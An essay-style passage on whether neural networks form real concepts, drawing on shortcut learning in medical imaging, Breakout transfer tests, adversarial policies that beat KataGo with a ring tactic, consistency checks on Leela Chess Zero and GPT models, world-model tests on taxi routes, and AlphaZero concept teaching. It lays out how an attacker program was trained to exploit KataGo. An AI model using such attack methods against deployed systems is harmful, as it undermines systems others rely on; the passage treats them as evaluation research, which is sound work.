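In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether features that only networks detect are real patterns in the world or artefacts of how networks process images. Lens flare is an artefact in this sense. The bright shapes in the photograph are not objects in front of the camera, but they depend on the sun and the lens, so a person who understands lenses can use them to work out where the sun was. A feature could similarly help a network to label pictures of frogs without being a property that scientists should add to their account of frogs. Buckner connects the question with Goodman's "grue", a predicate that fits every case so far but is still a bad basis for prediction.

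Networks with different designs often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example, but this agreement doesn't settle whether they have all found a real pattern. Networks tend to share training data and methods, so they may share artefacts, just as photographs from different cameras may all show lens flare.

Agreement with a method that doesn't involve networks would be better evidence. Researchers can measure the length of retinal blood vessels without a network, and it differed between the sexes in images the network had not seen. The pattern is therefore real, although it may come from the size of the eye. The X-ray cue is at least partly an artefact of how hospitals take and process images. Nobody has found anything to measure for most of the fragile features in ordinary photographs.

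### From a good score to a concept

Accurate sorting of new cases shows that the inputs contain information about the category and that the system uses it, but it may show little else. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks found information about diet in the X-rays, but it came from differences between groups of patients, such as which clinic they had attended. Few people would say that the networks had a concept of beer drinking.

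Even without a proxy of this kind, there may be no single cue to find. Suppose that men and women differ slightly in many features of the retina, and that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes. If the two averages are 0.3 standard deviations apart, one feature alone gives an AUC of 0.58, which a doctor would hardly notice. Now add up *n* such features that are independent of each other within each sex. The separation between the sexes grows with the square root of *n*, and

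AUC = Φ(0.3 × √*n* / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For *n* = 80 this gives Φ(1.90), or 0.97, the same as the score of Poplin and colleagues' network. Real features overlap, so it would take more of them, but a network can easily combine hundreds.

Ruling out cues one at a time is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because a cue that predicts race poorly on its own, as body mass index did (AUC 0.55), can still be part of a combination that predicts it very well. Such a combination is also hard to classify as a concept or a proxy. If sixty of its cues come from anatomy and twenty from the camera, it will lose only some of its accuracy at a hospital with different cameras.

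## Tests on altered cases and against hostile opponents

Evaluators can find out how much a network depends on a hospital's current cameras by altering the cases themselves, without waiting for the hospital to buy new ones. If a system groups cases by a concept, its answers should change when evaluators change a fact that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change only facts that don't. If it relies on a proxy, some of these alterations should make it give wrong answers.

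At the container port, planners could run the system on last month's arrivals with the serial numbers shuffled among the containers. If the placements get much worse, the system was using the numbers. If they don't, the planners have ruled out that proxy, but not search or a new combination of familiar concepts, since both would still work after the shuffle. Memorised layouts might not work, so this kind of test is mostly useful for telling concepts from proxies and stored answers.

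### Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. DeepMind trained a network to play it from the pixels and the score alone. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball breaks bricks from behind, and a widely shared video claimed that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" this. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, objected that the system didn't know what a tunnel or a wall was and had only learned what to do in particular situations.

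His evidence came from Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, who worked at a company called Vicarious. They trained A3C, a later DeepMind method, on ordinary Breakout and then changed the screen without letting it train any further. They compared it with their own program, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect about objects and plans with them. The average scores were:

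| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, objects labelled | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Extra wall in mid-screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that move elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The table omits A3C's score on the ordinary game, so we cannot tell how far its performance fell. Its scores also varied a great deal from game to game, and the company that ran the comparison had designed the winning system. Kansky and colleagues did address the possibility that A3C might have had the concept of a paddle but failed to recognise one in an odd place. They tested a second version that was given labels for the objects on the screen, and it still did badly.

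Kansky and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment, in which hitting a brick of one of six colours earned a point and hitting one of two other colours lost a point. During training the colours were in random places. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so a player who knew that colour mattered would aim at the good side. They found that A3C had no preference for either side. It averaged −3.8 from the image alone and 1.6 with labels, against 5.8 for the Schema Network. Each brick looked just as it had in training, so A3C can't have been confused by unfamiliar objects.

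Marcus describes crediting such a system with concepts like wall and paddle as "overattribution", a term from animal psychology. That seems right about A3C, but he also applies the term to DeepMind's earlier system, which Kansky and colleagues didn't test. The scores are evidence only against the concepts people had in mind. A3C might have had some other grouping, tied to one paddle height, but it would hardly be reusable if a shift of a few pixels could break it.

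### Training an attacker

Kansky and colleagues thought up their alterations themselves. When a system plays better than any human, evaluators can train another program to look for the cases that break it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a network with search, much as AlphaZero does. They trained the attacker as follows:

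1. The attacker starts with random weights and plays a frozen copy of KataGo over and over.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run that network on any position but can't see its weights.
3. It trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version of KataGo or let KataGo search more.

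The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, but on something close to a technicality. It got KataGo to pass, which helps to end the game, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the protected version. It also worked against KataGo without the protection:

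| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A visit is one step of the tree search. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, while the attacker used only 600. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked around the level of a beginner over more than 2,300 games on a public server.

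### The ring

A group of connected stones in Go dies when the opponent fills every empty point next to it, so players must constantly judge which groups are safe. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo plays black. The attacker opens so badly that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the attacker begins a small square group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones surround it and link up into a ring. Starting at move 74, the attacker takes over a hundred moves to enclose the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late at move 189. In most of the attacker's wins, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the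 capture.

People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone almost every time. Other players have used the ring against several other leading programs. Unlike AlphaGo's collapse after move 78, which happened once, this failure is repeatable, and anyone can describe how to produce it.

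A lost game can have many causes, so the best evidence about what KataGo misjudges comes from comparing nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues took boards with a complete ring of stones and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect which groups could survive or what the best next move was. Yet many versions of KataGo's network judged the two boards dramatically differently. KataGo's way of judging safety therefore agrees with the human concept in nearly all ordinary games but differs from it when stones form a ring.

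More search helps only up to a point. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600. But even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost while searching a million visits per move. This is consistent with a fault in the network, because a search that stops before the capture relies on the network's estimate of who is winning.

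### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers could still beat this defence and two others. The ring training made KataGo very good against the original attacker. After further training, however, that attacker used a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games against the KataGo of May 2024 at 65,536 visits per move. Another attacker, which used no ring, got KataGo to give away two stones when it needed to recapture one in reply and the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

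For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the latest KataGo. After nine rounds KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. The defence had some effect, since this attacker won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

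KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbouring patches. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker still beat it with rings in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They concluded that convolution isn't the cause, and they now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter rings and so may not learn to judge them. They haven't ruled out a problem with deep learning in general, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

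The second defence is the most informative about concepts. To a human, the rings in successive rounds differ only slightly and are about equally easy to handle, so a player who has understood one can deal with the next. KataGo learned to handle the rings in each round but remained vulnerable to those in the next, which is roughly how a system would behave if it had memorised a list of exceptions.

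Attackers look for whatever weaknesses remain. If a program judges 99.999 per cent of positions correctly and an attacker can try a hundred million, the attacker will have about a thousand mistakes to choose from. Any imperfect system would fail under those conditions, so a winning attack alone is very weak evidence about whether KataGo has a concept of safety. The pattern of failures is more informative, because so many have the same shape, one that a beginner can recognise, and because they kept coming back after training aimed directly at them.

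### Checking answers nobody can grade

In Go, the capture eventually shows who was right. Often nothing does, or not in time. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest comparing a system's answers with one another. Suppose evaluators know that whenever inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand in some relation *P*, the correct answers must stand in a relation *Q*. A system *f* is consistent if

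*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

If the inputs satisfy *P* and the answers don't satisfy *Q*, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

In chess, pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started, but every other rule is the same whichever way the board faces. So if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the position by 90 degrees can't affect who is winning. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They rotated and reflected each position and recorded the largest change in its rating. The change was over 0.25 for 0.6 per cent of the positions, or about 1,200, and over 0.5 for about 180. Turning or reflecting the board changed Leela's estimate of a player's chances of winning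 by up to 69 per cent.

They also checked whether Leela's rating of a position stayed the same after the move it recommended. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, it put Black's chances at zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Failures were much rarer when Fluri and colleagues swapped the two sides, giving White's position to Black and Black's to White. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.01 per cent of 400,000 positions. But programs in the AlphaZero family usually turn the board to face whoever is about to move before the network receives it, so the engineers may have built in most of this consistency, which would make it weak evidence of what the network learned. Leela may have done worse on the rotated boards partly because positions without pawns are rare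 in master games.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so adversarial testing is useful here too.

The same method works outside games. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, make bail decisions from criminal records. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when they made the record worse. They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to one, but 10.9 per cent of its answers badly violated this rule. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the figure to 2.9 per cent, but serious disagreements between its answers to differently worded versions of one question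 rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. These models are now several years old, but the results still show that fixing failures on one check need not fix failures on another, much as with KataGo's rings.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A chess program that rates every position as a draw would give the same rating after the board is rotated, and so would an endgame table.

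### The streets of Manhattan

A system can also be right nearly all the time while grouping cases in a way that makes little sense. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a simplified version of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and ignores the board will choose a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

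The main experiment in "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) used taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers turned the rides into sequences of directions and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The networks never received a map. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

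Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks grouped routes by where they end. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different streets. Any directions that one can follow from there, the other can follow too, so a network that accepts a continuation for one taxi and rejects it for the other has made what they call a compression error. Now suppose the taxis are at different corners. Some continuation must be possible from one and not from the other, such as "north, north, east" when one of the streets ends after a block. A network that fails to tell the corners apart in this way makes a distinction error. The researchers look at the shortest continuations that separate two corners and calculate

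recall = real differences that the network respects / all real differences

precision = differences the network draws that are real / all differences it draws.

If ten such continuations separate two corners and the network gets four of them right, its recall is 0.4. The random Connect 4 program has a recall of zero because it treats all boards alike.

The networks did poorly on these measures. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street maps that best fitted the networks' routes, the maps contained streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. These errors made route planning break down when the researchers forced detours. A driver with even a rough map of Manhattan in mind can find a way around a closed street, but a network that has learned only which turns tend to follow which may be unable to.

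These networks give every turn a nonzero probability, so researchers have to choose a cut-off below which a turn counts as rejected, and the result may depend on that choice. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes testing with adversarial sequences in a way that avoids such sensitive cut-offs.

### Kepler without Newton

Detours test the network on the task it was trained for. A tougher test gives it a new task that depends on the same facts. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits of planets from geometrical patterns. Isaac Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws or only patterns like Kepler's. They trained a transformer on simulated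 solar systems, and it predicted planets' paths accurately even in systems it hadn't met before.

They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. According to Newton the size of that force is

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law all along, a few examples should have been enough for it to get the rest right. Its forces were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's answers followed. The result was nonsense, and it was a different law for different parts of the data.

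For simpler worlds such as the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues measured the grouping directly. They repeatedly gave each possible state of the board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few examples, and compared its predictions on new inputs. They calculated two scores: the probability that two inputs leading to the same state get the same prediction, and the probability that two inputs leading to different states get different predictions. Both are necessary because a network that always answers 0 scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With random labels, even a perfect grouping gives different predictions for different states only half the time.

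The networks trained on Othello grouped boards more by which moves were legal next than by where the pieces were. This is a real grouping, and one would expect it from networks trained to predict legal moves. It works reasonably well as a substitute for the board, except on tasks that depend on the pieces themselves.

The orbit result is harder to interpret because the researchers decided in advance which concept to look for. Kepler would also have failed their test of force, although he had concepts that carried over from one planet to another. A network with its own unstated concept could fail for the same reason. The network's law also varied from one part of the data to another, which counts against any single concept of force, familiar or not. But symbolic regression looks for short formulas built from operations that people have chosen, so it might turn one law that needs a very long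 formula into several bad short ones.

### Strange errors and illusions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it goes too far to conclude from these failures that the system understands nothing. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a view like this in 2015, when they studied adversarial images and compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environment, and say that any single score combining these abilities would be arbitrary. AI systems work very differently from human brains, so we should expect them to fail in different places. A mistake that no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, therefore shows that the system has a blind spot,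 but doesn't on its own show that the system is stupid.

People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Nobody takes this as evidence that humans have no concept of length. Experts also make mistakes like this. Strong chess players wrongly believed for over a century that a certain fortress could hold.

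I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about intelligence in general, but claims about a particular concept are much easier to refute. KataGo could be highly intelligent and still have no concept that correctly covers the safety of rings. The comparison with illusions also leaves out how people recover from them. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them with a ruler and accept the result. We credit that person with a concept of length largely because they know how to settle the question. This resembles the requirement that an animal detect some of its own sorting errors. KataGo meets this standard only in part, since search corrected its judgement in eight of the ten easier positions and none of the five harder ones.

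Another defence is that a concept may be sound only within a limited range. Newton's mechanics gives wrong answers close to the speed of light, but engineers who use it still have a concept of mass. Rings are very rare in ordinary games of Go, so KataGo may have a good concept of safety for the games that people and programs normally play. This defence is reasonable, but it needs conditions, because otherwise it would excuse every proxy, including the port's serial numbers, which also work within a range. Anyone who claims that a system has a limited concept should have to say roughly where the range ends before the next test, and the system's answers within that range should stay the same when irrelevant details change.

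### Which failures count

Failures are the strongest evidence against a system having a concept when they follow a cue. If breaking the ring changes the verdict on board after board, with the rest of the position unchanged, the system is responding to the ring. The evidence is stronger if the failures occur in ordinary cases, as with the taxi routes, and not only in positions that an attacker spent months looking for. It is stronger still if training on some of the failures doesn't fix close variants, or if extra time to check doesn't help. A few rare errors with nothing in common are more like the slips of a tired expert. By these criteria, A3C does badly, Leela does fairly well, and KataGo is somewhere in between.

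These tests don't require evaluators to state the concept, which is a great advantage when nobody can. Fluri and colleagues didn't need to know how Leela assesses a position, only that rotating the position makes no difference to the result. An attacker needs to know even less, because it only has to win. If a determined attacker finds no weakness, the planners at the port will have learned more than they would from another year of good results.

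But someone still has to know which changes don't matter. The port's planners would have to rely on their own understanding of containers, which the system may have surpassed, although in chess the rules determine which changes are irrelevant. Suppose low serial numbers belong to older containers, which customs officers stop more often. Shuffling the numbers would remove real information and make the placements worse. Planners who didn't know about the link might conclude that the system had been using a proxy, when it was right to use the numbers.

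## Teaching experiments with AlphaZero's chess concepts

Evaluators who don't know which changes should matter can try a teaching experiment instead. They show a learner examples of the system's behaviour, then use a transfer test to see whether the learner does better on new cases of the same kind. If the learner improves, the examples probably had something in common, even if nobody can say what it was.

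Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives the full account.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues draw what humans know (H) and what machines know (M) as two overlapping circles. Most research on the internals of neural networks stays in the overlap, M ∩ H, because researchers look for concepts they already have. Schut and colleagues wanted to look in M − H, which contains what only machines know. They also place AlphaGo's move 37 there.

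The diagram makes the boundary of human knowledge look clearer than it is. An idea that only one grandmaster has could go on either side.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a minimal unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help with a task. This definition allows a practical test, since someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to find the beaks on new birds. But it also requires a concept to be teachable, so it excludes anything AlphaZero used all the time that nobody else could learn.

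### Comparing good and bad lines of play

Schut and colleagues started with positions from AlphaZero's own games and picked those where AlphaZero and an earlier, slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves. The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo chess rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the other. Whatever makes them disagree is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is more likely to be complicated.

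In each position, AlphaZero's tree search examines many lines of play. Schut and colleagues compare the line it chose with one it rated lower or visited less often, and they ignore pairs that came out nearly equal. If the chosen line is better because it has more of some concept, such as active pieces, there may be a direction in the network's activations along which it scores higher at every step. To find that direction, they solve this problem:

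minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here **v** is the concept vector, with one number for each activation in the layer being studied. The activations after *t* moves are **z**ₜ⁺ on the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ on the weaker one, and *T* is the length of the line. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in **v**. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, and the method uses this sparsity to leave out irrelevant information.

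For example, suppose a layer has only two activations. On the chosen line they are (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and on the weaker line they are (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The vectors (1, 0) and (1, −1) both give the chosen line a higher score at each step. The method prefers (1, 0), because its numbers add up to 1 and not 2. (Taken literally, the formula would prefer a vector of zeros to either, so in practice the chosen line has to win by some minimum amount.)

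Some plans are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. To narrow down the answer, Schut and colleagues also add weaker lines that leave the chosen line at later points:

**v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T̃*

Here *j* is the step where a weaker line branches off, and *T̃* is the latest such step, generally *T* − 5.

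Even with these additions, each vector has far more components than conditions to satisfy. A line of ten moves with five branching points gives at most 50 inequalities, while layer 19, one of the two layers searched, has 16,384 activations. Some vector will therefore fit almost any position, so finding one is not evidence of a concept. It may describe only the position it came from. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some or many of their vectors describe only one position or stand for concepts people already have, and they use two filters to remove them.

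### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

The teachability filter depends on prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector gives AlphaZero's chosen line a higher score than a weaker one at every step. Schut and colleagues divide a concept's prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student is a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training, which can already play chess but should not know the concept yet. They measure how much it knows by how often it agrees with the finished AlphaZero, the teacher:

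overlap = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[top move of π_student(*x*) = top move of π_teacher(*x*)]

For a position *x*, π(*x*) is the set of probabilities that a policy network gives to the legal moves. The term in brackets is 1 if both networks give the same move the highest probability and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums this over the *N* test positions. If the two agree in 9 of 50 positions, the overlap is 0.18. The student for each concept is the latest copy with an overlap below 0.2.

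Training then adjusts the student to reduce

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(*x*), π_student(*x*)),

where the sum covers the training prototypes. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each move, it takes the teacher's probability *p* and the student's probability *q*, and adds up *p* × log(*p*/*q*). If the teacher gives two moves 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher.

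After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. They could not have memorised the answers, because the test positions were new. Schut and colleagues also trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's answers, and these students improved much less on the concept's test positions. This is good evidence that the prototypes contain something students can apply to new positions.

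But the students who learned from prototypes also improved more on *random* positions than the students who trained on random positions. So part of what they learned from the prototypes was useful for chess in general and not specific to one concept. The same may well be true of human students.

According to Schut and colleagues, choosing students by the 0.2 rule removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The rule seems to drop a concept when every earlier copy of AlphaZero already knows it too well to serve as a student, which could just mean that AlphaZero learned the concept early. The high removal rate therefore may not mean that AlphaZero can teach hardly any of what it knows.

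### Measuring novelty inside AlphaZero

The other filter is meant to remove concepts that humans already have. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in the activations (the rank). In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. The ranks differed little or not at all in the layers between, so they searched for concepts in layers 19 and 23.

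Each concept vector then received a novelty score:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The vectors **u**ᵢʰ are the main directions in the activations for human games, and **u**ᵢᵃ are those for AlphaZero's games. Each sum uses the first *k* directions from its set. The weights βᵢ and γᵢ bring each sum as close as possible to **v**, and each squared length is the remaining error. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the concept better than the human ones do.

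Suppose **v** is (3, 4), *k* is 1, the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce only the 3, leaving an error of 4² = 16, while AlphaZero's can reproduce only the 4, leaving an error of 3² = 9. The novelty score is 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

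Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, which is a weakness of this measure. The "human" directions are AlphaZero's activations on human games, so they don't represent what the players were thinking. AlphaZero learned from its own games, and a network probably makes finer distinctions among positions like those it trained on, so its own games could have a higher rank even if it has no concept that humans lack. Players also know ideas from books and analysis that they rarely get to use, and such an idea could pass as new. Conversely, a concept that no human has could fail the test if human games contain many positions where it applies.

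Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure of novelty because they think relying on verbal descriptions would be worse. Any description of a new concept will resemble old concepts because it uses old words, and chess players could argue indefinitely about whether a complicated sacrifice is new. This is a fair reason to use the measure as a filter, but it is less convincing as proof that the concepts that pass are outside human knowledge.

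### Four grandmasters

All four participants had held world championship titles of some kind. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are not matched to names. Three participants studied three concepts each and one studied four, and no two studied the same set.

In phase 1, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype, and its solution was AlphaZero's move. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions and the lines of play behind them. In phase 3, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or explained any concept in words. In each phase, the grandmasters also wrote a summary of their thinking.

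| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster +6 per cent, apparently because it divides the one extra puzzle by 16 and ignores that phase 3 had only 15.)

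The participant with the lowest first score gained most, and the one with the highest gained least. Chance would produce part of this pattern, because a very low first score is usually followed by a higher one. But the same effect should also pull high scores down, and nobody's overall score fell. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A queen for two lesser pieces

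In one puzzle, White must choose a ninth move. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, on g5. Black attacks it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the one the grandmaster would have reached, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

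The reason for provoking that pawn move appears a few moves later. Black castles, and after some exchanges White's queen stands in the middle of the board. Black attacks it by moving a knight out of a bishop's way. White takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

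Players have always provoked weaknesses and occasionally sacrificed queens. Schut and colleagues agree that the elements of this plan are known individually, but they were surprised to see them together in a position like this. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a simpler explanation for why a grandmaster would miss the move. Strong players often know an idea and notice it on the board, but reject it because they overlook one critical move several steps later. If that happened here, the puzzle is an example of AlphaZero's advantage in search.

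Another puzzle for the same concept looks different. White quietly moves the queen to d2, preparing to push and sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical threats against the opponent's weak points for long-term and defensive purposes. They admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common, and their description would fit a good deal of strong chess. They also tested the vector for statistical links to named concepts, and found links to having more space and to recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. The grandmaster may therefore have learned something that neither the student nor the researchers could define, but an improvement of two puzzles is weak evidence.

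### Recomputing the standard error

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary if they repeated the experiment with other concepts. The average is about seven times its standard error, which would be very strong evidence that the scores really rose.

The average is easy to confirm. The grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles in phase 3 than in phase 1, and 11/13 is 0.85. The standard error is harder to accept. For privacy reasons Schut and colleagues haven't published the score for each concept, but the published totals set a minimum. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, eight changes are gains, three are zero, two are losses, and they add up to 11. The most even way to do this is to have two losses of one puzzle, three gains of one and five gains of two. The squares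 of these changes add up to 25, so the standard error is

√[(25 − 11²/13) / (13 × 12)] = 0.32.

Any less even set of changes gives a larger figure, so 0.12 can't be the standard error of these 13 changes. The square root of 0.12 is about 0.35, so somebody may have forgotten to take the square root, but this is a guess.

With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. This is still statistically significant by the usual convention, but it is the best case. If one of the losses was two puzzles and two of the gains were three, the standard error could be 0.41, and the interval would just include zero. If the sizes of the changes are ignored, ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the eight gains and two losses about 11 per cent of the time. The scores probably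 did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even a real improvement could be due to priming, a possibility Schut and colleagues raise. After a dozen puzzles with counterintuitive answers, a player may look for counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that a few examples are less likely to influence top players than weaker ones, because top players search for unobvious ideas all the time.

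This reply has some force, but priming would not have to change much to produce the whole effect. Suppose that AlphaZero's move is a grandmaster's second choice in 60 per cent of the puzzles and doesn't occur to them in the rest. If they play their second choice 40 per cent of the time, they will solve 24 per cent of the puzzles. If the lessons teach them only to distrust their first choice, so that they play the second 80 per cent of the time, they will solve 48 per cent. These rates are invented, but the results are close to the grandmasters' actual totals of 25 per cent before the lessons and 47 per cent after.

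Researchers could tell the difference by adding positions where the natural move is best. A player who had only become suspicious of natural moves would get more of these wrong. In the invented example, accuracy on them would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. A player who had learned when the strange move works would do as well as before. Phase 3 contained only puzzles for the concepts, so it could not distinguish the two.

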